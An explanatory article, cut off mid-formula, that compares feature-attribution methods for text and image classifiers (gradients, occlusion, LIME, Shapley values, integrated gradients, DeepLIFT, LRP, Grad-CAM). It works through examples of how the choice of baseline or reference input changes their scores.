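# Comparing feature-attribution methods on text and image classifiers, and how the choice of baseline changes the result

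## What feature attribution is and what "baseline" means

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. In a photograph the parts are pixels or patches of pixels, and in a film review they are words. Researchers have published dozens of these methods over the past decade, including LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and regularly rank them against one another. Most of the methods, and most of the tests used to rank them, need a stand-in for "no information here". Researchers call this stand-in a baseline, and changing it can change the scores, the test results or both.

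### Scores for pixels and words

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses a typical one, Inception V4, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and gets more than 80% of unseen photographs right. For each photograph, the network computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. If the goldfinch logit is the highest, the prediction is "goldfinch", and that logit is the number to explain.

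An attribution divides the number among the pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and practitioners usually add up their scores. Single pixels mean little to a human reader, so some methods score larger pieces. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which scores super-pixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike.

Text must first be turned into numbers. The model cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of numbers learned in training. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, built two small classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their vocabulary has 5,000 words, each with an embedding of 32 numbers, and a review can run to 500 words. Each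 classifier therefore takes in 16,000 numbers (500 × 32) and returns a single sentiment score. Gradient-based methods score each of these numbers separately, and Ancona and colleagues add up the 32 scores for each word. For the review "This movie is great", most people would expect a high score for "great" and a score near zero for "is".

The output to explain is a function f of an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), and an attribution is a list of d scores, one for each feature's contribution to f(x). A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes f to be the logit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, lets f range from 0 to 1, like a probability. In both cases the scores apply to only one input, so a word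 that scores high in one review may contribute nothing in another.

Developers want such scores largely to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's scores for one post highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same headers, so the high accuracy didn't reveal the problem. In a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, Sundararajan and colleagues similarly found that the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards "yes or no".

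A developer looking for a spurious cue like this will probably read only the five or ten top-scoring words, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact size. If the header words had ranked fortieth, the developer would probably have missed them.

### Faithful or merely convincing

The word "Posting" is a strange reason to classify a post as atheist, and an attribution method that always favoured sensible-looking words would have hidden this fault in the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relies on, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

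Neither plausibility nor faithfulness guarantees the other. In the goldfinch photograph that Sturmfels and colleagues use, integrated gradients gives high scores to the green background. This may be an error, or the network may have learned to associate goldfinches with foliage, in which case the attribution is faithful even though it looks implausible. Examining the picture more closely can't determine which explanation is correct.

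Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the opposite case with an invented system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted content words, and they make better decisions as a result. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this kind of practical benefit as a third quality, utility. The invented system has plenty of utility but no faithfulness, because its highlights have no connection with how the model works.

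For a developer looking for header words, faithfulness matters most, and it is the hardest of these qualities to measure. People can't simply judge it by eye because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". There is usually no known correct attribution to compare against either. When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the model, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish the two. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, many of which remove features.

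### Compared with what?

If the word "great" mattered to a prediction, the prediction would have been different without it. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the observation that people who blame an outcome on a cause are implicitly comparing the outcome with what happens when the cause is absent. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this idea back to John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in everything but one circumstance.

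Changing the baseline can reverse which feature appears more important. Ancona and colleagues imagine a formula that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the amount in a first investment plus 10 times the amount in a second. For someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the formula predicts $115,000. Compared with a baseline of investing nothing, the first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. If the baseline is instead $95,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second, the first contributes only $5,250, while the second still contributes $10,000. The ranking flips even though the formula and the investor are the same. Both results are correct relative to their baselines, but a reader can't tell from the scores alone which baseline was used.

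Most classifiers have no input that means "absent". An image network, for example, needs a value for every pixel. Covert and colleagues list ways around this. One is to train a separate model for every combination of features, which requires more than a million models for 20 features. Another is to blank out features during training, so that the model learns to treat a zero as "missing". This works if the developer trained the original model that way; otherwise, the explanation describes a different model. In practice, most methods replace the removed features with zero, a flat grey, a blurred copy of the image, or values from other examples.

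Any filler is a value that a real input could have, or is close to one. Ancona and colleagues point out that a black pixel can be a placeholder for a missing pixel or part of a black cat. Many text models accept sentences of any length, so a word can be deleted instead of replaced, but deletion can break the grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of deleting "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves "This movie great". If the output changes, the change may come partly from the broken grammar and only partly from the loss of the word.

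Sturmfels and colleagues give a clear example of a baseline with the wrong meaning. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from a table of measurements, including blood sugar, and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The developer uses a row of zeros as the baseline, a common way to represent missing information. But a blood sugar reading of zero would be fatal in a real patient, so it is a poor stand-in for a missing one. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's score by the difference between its actual value and its baseline value. If a patient's blood sugar reading is zero, that difference is also zero, so blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk, even though it caused the prediction.

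A baseline of zero blood sugar also distorts the scores of healthy patients, though less visibly. Their blood-sugar scores measure how their risk differs from that of someone with no sugar in the blood, which is of little use to a doctor. An average reading would be a better baseline, but patients with average blood sugar would then get a score of zero on that feature, because any value equal to the baseline scores zero.

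In real data sets, too, zero can be a meaningful value. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where the disease is an absence of the normal waves of muscle contraction, which can show up as low values. A baseline of zeros therefore suppresses the scores in the region a doctor needs to see. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) notes that when a table column codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is the first category.

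Even a baseline of zero means different things depending on how the input is represented. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, in which every pixel intensity is zero. Ancona and colleagues rescale their images to run from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey. Haug and colleagues rescale numerical columns so that the average becomes zero. If the blood-sugar column had been rescaled this way, a row of zeros would have described an average patient, and the example would no longer work. In text models the usual choice is an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word.

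They also set two conditions for a good baseline, which are easy to confuse. The model's output for the class in question should be near zero, and the baseline should carry no signal. A slightly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" and so meet the first condition. It fails the second because it still shows a microscope, and traces of the microscope can appear in the attribution scores.

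### Three meanings of one word

So far, "baseline" has meant the reference an attribution method uses for comparison. Papers on attribution also use the word in two other senses, sometimes within a few pages of each other, so each sense needs its own name.

A *reference input* is the input an attribution method compares against, and it is meant to carry no information. Examples are a black image and an all-zero row of measurements. Sarpong and Commey note that every additive method, in which the scores add up to a total, needs a reference input, whether the user chooses it or the method has it built in.

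Many tests check an attribution by removing the pixels or words with the highest scores and measuring how far the output falls. These tests put a *replacement value* where each removed pixel or word was. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) uses "baseline" in this sense, to mean the rule for filling removed pixels with zeros, noise, an average or something else.

A *comparison method* is an established method against which researchers measure a new one. Ribeiro and colleagues use "baseline" in this sense when they compare LIME with a simpler procedure "chosen as a baseline".

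The first two senses are easy to confuse because some methods remove features themselves. LIME greys out super-pixels to see how the prediction changes. It uses the grey to compute its scores, so an image with every super-pixel greyed out counts as its reference input. The grey would be a replacement value only if a test used it to check existing scores.

The three meanings of "baseline" become hard to separate when a paper ranks methods. In the experiments of Ancona and colleagues, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use zero as their reference input. The comparison method is occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and takes the change in the output as that feature's score. The test sets randomly chosen groups of features to zero and checks whether the change in the output matches the sum of their scores. When a group has only one member, the test repeats the calculation that produced the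 occlusion score, so no method can do better than occlusion. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that this holds by construction. If the test replaced features with grey or noise instead of zero, occlusion would lose this guarantee and might no longer rank first.

Picard and colleagues go further and argue that any replacement value will favour some attribution methods over others. If they are right, a claim that one method beats another is incomplete without the reference inputs, the replacement value and the test used. This matters to a developer who uses a published ranking to choose a method for finding spurious cues. If a classifier relies on black borders around the photographs of one class, integrated gradients with a black reference input will give every pixel in those borders a score of zero, whatever the method's rank.

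## How the standard methods compute their scores

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between the input and the reference input, so a black border scores zero under a black reference. The other standard methods also depend on an assumption about what "missing" means, and in some of them the user never sets it. Two methods can therefore disagree because they calculate scores differently or because they define "missing" differently.

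### Gradients

The gradient of f for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Neural-network software already computes gradients for training, so a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all features. Researchers call an image of these values, often with the signs dropped, a saliency map.

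In the formula for the investor's capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, the gradients are 1.05 and 10 regardless of how much the investor has put in. Ancona and colleagues call this a local attribution because it describes the response to a tiny change, not how much each investment has contributed so far. A plain gradient has no reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider this a limitation because the gradient at one point doesn't show how the output behaves over a range of inputs. Their paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced the current form of DeepLIFT.

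Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The idea behind gradient × input comes from linear models, where practitioners routinely inspect each coefficient times its feature value. In the investor example, the method gives the same scores as comparing with investing nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it has a built-in reference input of all zeros, since xᵢ is the same as xᵢ − 0. The user doesn't choose this reference and may not know it is there. Any pixel stored as zero scores zero, whether zero represents black or mid-grey.

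Both methods fail where the output has flattened. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Gradient × input can miss an input's contribution when the output has saturated, meaning that small changes in the input no longer affect it. An example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1, but the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet the output would have been 0 if x had been 0, so x accounts for all of it. A sentiment model could saturate in the same way on a review so full of praise that one more kind word makes no difference.

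The gradient can also jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider ReLU(x − 10), which is zero until x reaches 10 and then rises with a gradient of 1. Just below 10, gradient × input gives x a score of zero. At x = 10.1 the score is 10.1, about a hundred times the output of 0.1.

On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients, which avoids both of these problems, did about as well as gradient × input. They concluded that neither problem is common on that data.

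### Occlusion

Occlusion scores a feature by the drop in output after its removal:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

Occlusion compares the model's output on the original input with its output on copies that each lack one piece. The reference input is whatever fills the gap, usually zero or grey, but the model never runs on a completely empty input. Occlusion needs no gradients, so it works on any model. For the saturated function at x = 2, it correctly gives f(2) − f(0) = 1.

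Running the model once per feature is slow, so on images people usually slide a patch across the picture and score whole patches. They then also have to choose the patch size. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

Removing one feature at a time can give misleading scores when features can substitute for each other. Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-input version of the saturated function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), at the point (1, 1). The output is 1 and stays 1 when either input alone is set to zero, so occlusion gives both inputs a score of zero even though nothing else produced the output. Similarly, if either "great" or "superb" is enough to make a classifier label a review positive, the label will not seem to depend on either word when the review contains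 both.

### LIME

LIME, described by Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many features at once, in random combinations, and fits a simple model to the results.

1. Divide the input into parts a person can understand: words for text, super-pixels for images. Represent the input by a list of ones, one for each part.
2. Make N random masks by switching some of the ones to zeros. The number of parts that stay is itself random.
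3. Turn each mask z′ back into a real input z by removing the parts marked zero, and record the model's output f(z).
4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance (cosine distance for text, ordinary Euclidean distance for images), and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Select at most K parts with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model g to those K parts by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

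The coefficients of g are the scores, and every part outside the chosen K gets a score of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 for photographs. With N = 5,000, explaining a prediction of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining the Inception network's classification of a photograph took about ten minutes.

LIME's reference input corresponds to a mask of all zeros, and it depends on what step 3 does. The newsgroup classifier in the original paper uses only which words occur, so LIME can drop a word by setting its count to zero, and the reference is an empty post. If a model uses word order, the user can either delete the word and close the gap, which makes the reference an empty sentence, or replace the word with a placeholder token, which makes the reference a row of placeholders. The model may respond differently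 to these two references.

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as greying out super-pixels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes it as replacing a super-pixel with an average of neighbouring pixels. A patch of clear sky would stay much the same if averaged with its neighbours, but would turn grey if greyed out. If a paper reports only "LIME", readers can't tell which replacement it used.

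The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone is in every super-pixel, so the presence or absence of particular super-pixels cannot explain the label.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a way of dividing the proceeds of joint work, which machine-learning researchers took over from game theory. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one after another and noting how much the output changes as each arrives. The change depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

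φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over all groups of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores add up to the output for the full input minus the output when no features are present.

The exact sum needs the model's output for all 2ᴹ groups. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's recovers the same values if it weights the masks by

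π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of parts present and C(M, |z′|) counts the masks with that many parts. They called the method KernelSHAP. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or removes one gets a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five gets 0.0014, about seventy times less. LIME's weights, by contrast, are highest for masks that keep nearly everything. The formula gives infinite weight to the full mask and the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. In practice KernelSHAP samples some of the masks and estimates the rest of the pattern from those.

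The definition of v(S) determines what it means for a feature to be "absent". Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the features in S with the one being explained. That average is hard to estimate, so they simplify it with two assumptions. If the features are independent, one can replace those outside S with values from random training examples and average the outputs. If the model is also linear, it is enough to replace them once with their average values. Neither assumption holds for a deep network that classifies photographs, because the network is nonlinear and neighbouring pixels are strongly related. The two approximations can also give different results. Suppose a feature is −1 in half the examples and 1 in the rest, and the model computes its ReLU. The average output is 0.5, but the output for the average value is 0.

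### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. It follows a straight path from the reference input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The model receives the reference input at α = 0, the actual input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. With a black reference input, the blends are the same photograph at increasing brightness. For the saturated function with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

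The user explicitly chooses the reference input here. Sarpong and Commey show how this choice affects the scores, using the product x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). If the reference is (0, 0), both features rise together and each scores 0.5. If it is (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1.

Occlusion is closely related to integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues rewrite the occlusion formula, with zero as the fill, as the feature's value times its average gradient while that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value, whereas integrated gradients moves all the features together. Later variants of integrated gradients, such as Sequential Integrated Gradients for text, change the path.

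No one can compute the integral exactly for a deep network, so programs replace it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

φᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With m = 1 and a reference of zero, the estimate is gradient × input. For the saturated function, five steps fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps, it is 0.96.

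The exact integrated-gradients scores are usually unknown, but they must add up to f(x) − f(x′). To see why, let g(α) be the model's output at fraction α of the path. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that slope from 0 to 1 gives both f(x) − f(x′) and the total of the scores, so the two are equal. This property is called completeness, and it provides a check on the number of steps, m. If the computed scores don't add up to something close to f(x) − f(x′), the user needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output changed more erratically.

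The check detects only whether too few steps were used. With enough steps, the scores add up for every reference input, even an unsuitable one such as zero blood sugar.

GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, averages the same calculation over many reference inputs. It repeatedly picks a training example as x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, computes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, and takes the mean. Despite the name, the scores need not be Shapley values, because with a single reference input GradientSHAP is a randomly sampled version of integrated gradients.

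### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT has a similar goal but needs far less computation. It runs the network forward on the reference input and again on the actual input, and records the difference Δ in each neuron's activation. It then makes one backward pass, dividing the difference in the output among the neurons that caused it. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions to add up to the whole difference at every step, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness by design for the networks they had in mind.

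At a linear layer, an input with weight w contributes w × Δx to the change in output. At a nonlinear step with one input, such as a ReLU, the *Rescale* rule assigns the whole change in output to the change in that input. The ratio Δy/Δx, called the multiplier, replaces the gradient used in ordinary backpropagation. To score an input feature, the method multiplies the multipliers along each route from the feature to the output, adds up the routes, and multiplies the sum by the feature's Δx.

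In the saturated function, the ReLU's input moves from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 2, and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5. The steps before and after the ReLU each reverse the sign, so the overall multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Multiplying by Δx = 2 gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients.

Ancona and colleagues proved that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation, except that at each nonlinear step it uses the average slope between the reference and the actual value instead of the slope at the actual value. This makes the method easy to program. It also explains why DeepLIFT often approximates integrated gradients well in simple networks. DeepLIFT averages at each neuron separately, while integrated gradients averages over the network as a whole.

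Rescale can hide a feature when positive and negative influences cancel inside a neuron. The *RevealCancel* rule therefore treats them separately. It splits the change in the neuron's input into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻, and it measures the effect of the positive part both before and after adding the negative one:

Δy⁺ = ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰) ] + ½ [ f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) ]

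Here f is the neuron's function and x⁰ is its input under the reference. The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two parts. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a two-player game within a single neuron. RevealCancel isn't always preferable. On artificial DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noise when they kept Rescale in the early layers and used RevealCancel only in the later, fully connected one. They suggest that small opposing inputs to a neuron that never fires may be noise, and that RevealCancel can still assign them scores.

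The user chooses the reference input, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise basing that choice on what the user wants to measure differences against. They used zeros for MNIST because the background of those images is zero. For DNA, they used the typical frequency of each of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

The scores also depend on whether they are computed for the logit or the probability. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the model converts it to a probability. At the reference input (0, 0), the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0), it is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100), it is also almost 1, but x₁ gets only 0.25, although its contribution to the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute scores for the logit.

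Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that appears in many comparisons, also works backward layer by layer. It starts with the output itself instead of a difference from a reference, and gives each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. Lundberg and Lee treat LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference value fixed at zero, so its reference is implicit, as in gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues showed that the most common version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input in networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs.

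### Attention and layer normalisation

The DeepLIFT rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models, also multiply quantities that each depend on the input. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of vectors, called values, computed from all the tokens. The network also computes the weights from the tokens, by multiplying two further sets of vectors, the queries and the keys, and converting the results into shares that add up to 1. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the token.

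Ancona and colleagues showed that products break DeepLIFT's completeness, using the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). Between the reference (0, 0) and the point (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale slopes are 0.5 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second, and the gradient of the product with respect to each factor is 1, so the scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1. They add up to 2, but completeness requires them to add up to the change in output, which is 1. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which do add up to 1. The same problem can occur in any implementation that replaces the slopes of the activation functions but uses the ordinary gradient for multiplications.

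An early attempt to apply DeepLIFT to a transformer ran into this problem. In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, a student report, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) used DeepLIFT to explain which tokens led the language model BERT to its answer to a question. They wrote their own backward pass because the software's standard mechanism didn't support modules as complex as BERT's, and they changed DeepLIFT's propagation algorithm to save memory. They don't specify the rule for products or the reference input, so it is hard to know how comparable their scores are with other DeepLIFT scores.

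*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the usual rules for LRP, which treat the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants and pass the scores back through the values alone. AttnLRP also passes scores back through the calculation of the attention weights. When the weights are held constant, the attribution takes the attention pattern as given, so a word like "not" that matters because it shifts attention to another word may get little credit for doing so.

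This choice can change the results considerably. *Playing the Network Backward* holds the weights constant, and in one configuration its method scored 0.711 on a measure of how much of the attribution falls within the outline of the object in a photograph. The score fell to 0.624 with ordinary gradients through the attention layers. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the attribution is more faithful, but the difference shows that "LRP on a transformer" can refer to more than one method.

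### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies only to image networks built from convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors over the picture. Each detector k in the last such layer produces a coarse grid Aᵏ that shows where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over that grid to get a weight αₖ, and then computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The result is enlarged to the size of the picture, giving a smooth heat map that is useful for locating an object but too coarse to score single pixels. The scores don't add up to the logit or to any change in it. The user sets no reference input, but each weight multiplies an activation, so a detector with zero activation contributes nothing. In effect, the reference is zero activation at an inner layer, and there may be no picture that produces it.

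### One function, three answers

The function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, is simple enough to work through by hand with nearly every method. Sundararajan and colleagues use it at the point (1, 3), where the output is 1, with a reference input of (0, 0), where the output is 0. A classifier might behave this way if it needed two cues and its confidence depended on the weaker one.

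The methods that remove features need only four outputs: f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 3) = 0 and f(1, 3) = 1. DeepLIFT also needs a network that computes the function, and Shrikumar and colleagues use x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
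| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |

Integrated gradients follows the path (α, 3α). Along this path, x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

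Under Rescale, the ReLU's input moves from 0 to −2 while its output stays at 0. Its multiplier is therefore 0/−2 = 0, and only the direct connection from x₁ to the output contributes to the scores. RevealCancel splits the −2 into +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 1 if added first and by 0 if added second, which averages to 0.5. The negative part's effect averages to −0.5 in the same way. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so x₁ gets a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

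The Shapley values use the only two orders in which the features can be added. If x₁ is added first, it changes the output by f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, and x₂ then changes it by 1. In the other order, x₂ changes it by 0 and x₁ by 1.

LIME has four possible masks. When every mask has equal weight and the linear model includes a constant term, each coefficient is the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent. Weighting masks by their closeness to the original input changes the coefficients. If each removed feature halves a mask's weight, the same fit gives both features a score of 2/3. The more steeply the weights fall, the closer the scores come to 1 and 1, the scores occlusion gives. On this function, changing LIME's kernel width therefore moves its scores from one method's result to another's.

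None of these answers is a mistake. The three methods that give (1, 0) reflect the fact that, at (1, 3), a small increase in x₁ would raise the output and a small increase in x₂ would not. Occlusion reflects the fact that removing either feature reduces the output to zero. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly because neither feature produces any output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients, concede that the preference between its answer and the even split is "somewhat subjective". The next section discusses whether mathematical axioms can settle it.

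The reference input has a larger effect here than the choice of method. Changing it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) gives x₁ its actual value from the start. Integrated gradients, both DeepLIFT rules, Shapley values, LIME and occlusion then no longer disagree, and all give (0, 1). This reverses the ranking from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale, which had put x₁ first. Gradient × input still gives (1, 0) because its reference is fixed.

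### What recent papers compare against

A paper that proposes a new method usually tests it against most of the methods above. For example, *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to produce attributions directly and compares it with 14 established methods on images and eight on text.

| Kind of method | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | saliency, gradient × input, guided backpropagation | saliency |
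| Gradients along a path | integrated gradients, expected gradients | integrated gradients, GradientSHAP |
| Backward rules | DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, LRP | DeepLIFT |
| Removing features | occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | occlusion, feature ablation, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Maps from inner layers | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM | none |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. DeepLIFT SHAP combines DeepLIFT's backward pass with Shapley values. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM weight the feature maps differently from Grad-CAM.

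The standard methods for image transformers increasingly include ones with rules for attention. The main comparison in *Playing the Network Backward*, on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, includes the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), KernelSHAP, a version of LRP, AttnLRP and two other methods made for transformers. The paper's comparisons on two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, also include the Grad-CAM family.

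Methods with the same name in these lists can involve very different calculations. Guo and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with 10 samples per explanation, while *Playing the Network Backward* divides each image into 80 super-pixels and uses 2,208 samples. Ten samples are too few to determine 80 separate scores, or one for every word in a long review.

In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, LIME also used 10 samples and had the worst average rank of all the methods on both of their models for IMDb film reviews. This is weak evidence about how LIME performs with the 5,000 samples that Ribeiro and colleagues used. Integrated gradients, by contrast, used 20 steps on text and 30 on images, at or near the low end of the range its developers recommend. Both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used a reference input of zero throughout.

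Even when a paper lists its settings, they may not be enough to interpret its ranking of methods. On text, Guo and colleagues ran occlusion with a window of one, which replaces one feature at a time. Feature ablation as usually defined does the same, so the two should give nearly the same scores. But on a transformer that sorts news articles by topic, occlusion had an average rank of 2.7 and feature ablation 8.5. The difference presumably comes from how the two programs group the features or what they replace them with, which the published settings don't specify.

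## What the mathematical axioms settle and what they leave open

For min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values split it evenly. Experiments can't easily settle which is better, because nobody knows the correct scores. Sundararajan and colleagues considered two kinds of experiment and trusted neither. One changes the top-scoring pixels and measures how far the output drops, but the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, which could itself cause the drop. The other checks how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but a network may also use the surroundings, such as the leaf a butterfly is sitting on. They instead wrote down properties a good method should have, called axioms, and looked for methods that have them.

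### The axioms

Each axiom concerns a function f, an input x and a reference input x′.

- *Sensitivity*: if x and x′ differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Linearity*: if f is a weighted sum of two models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
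- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal scores.
- *Dummy*: a feature that the function ignores gets a score of zero.

Gradient × input fails sensitivity on the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where it gives the only feature a score of zero. DeepLIFT passes that test but fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

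f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

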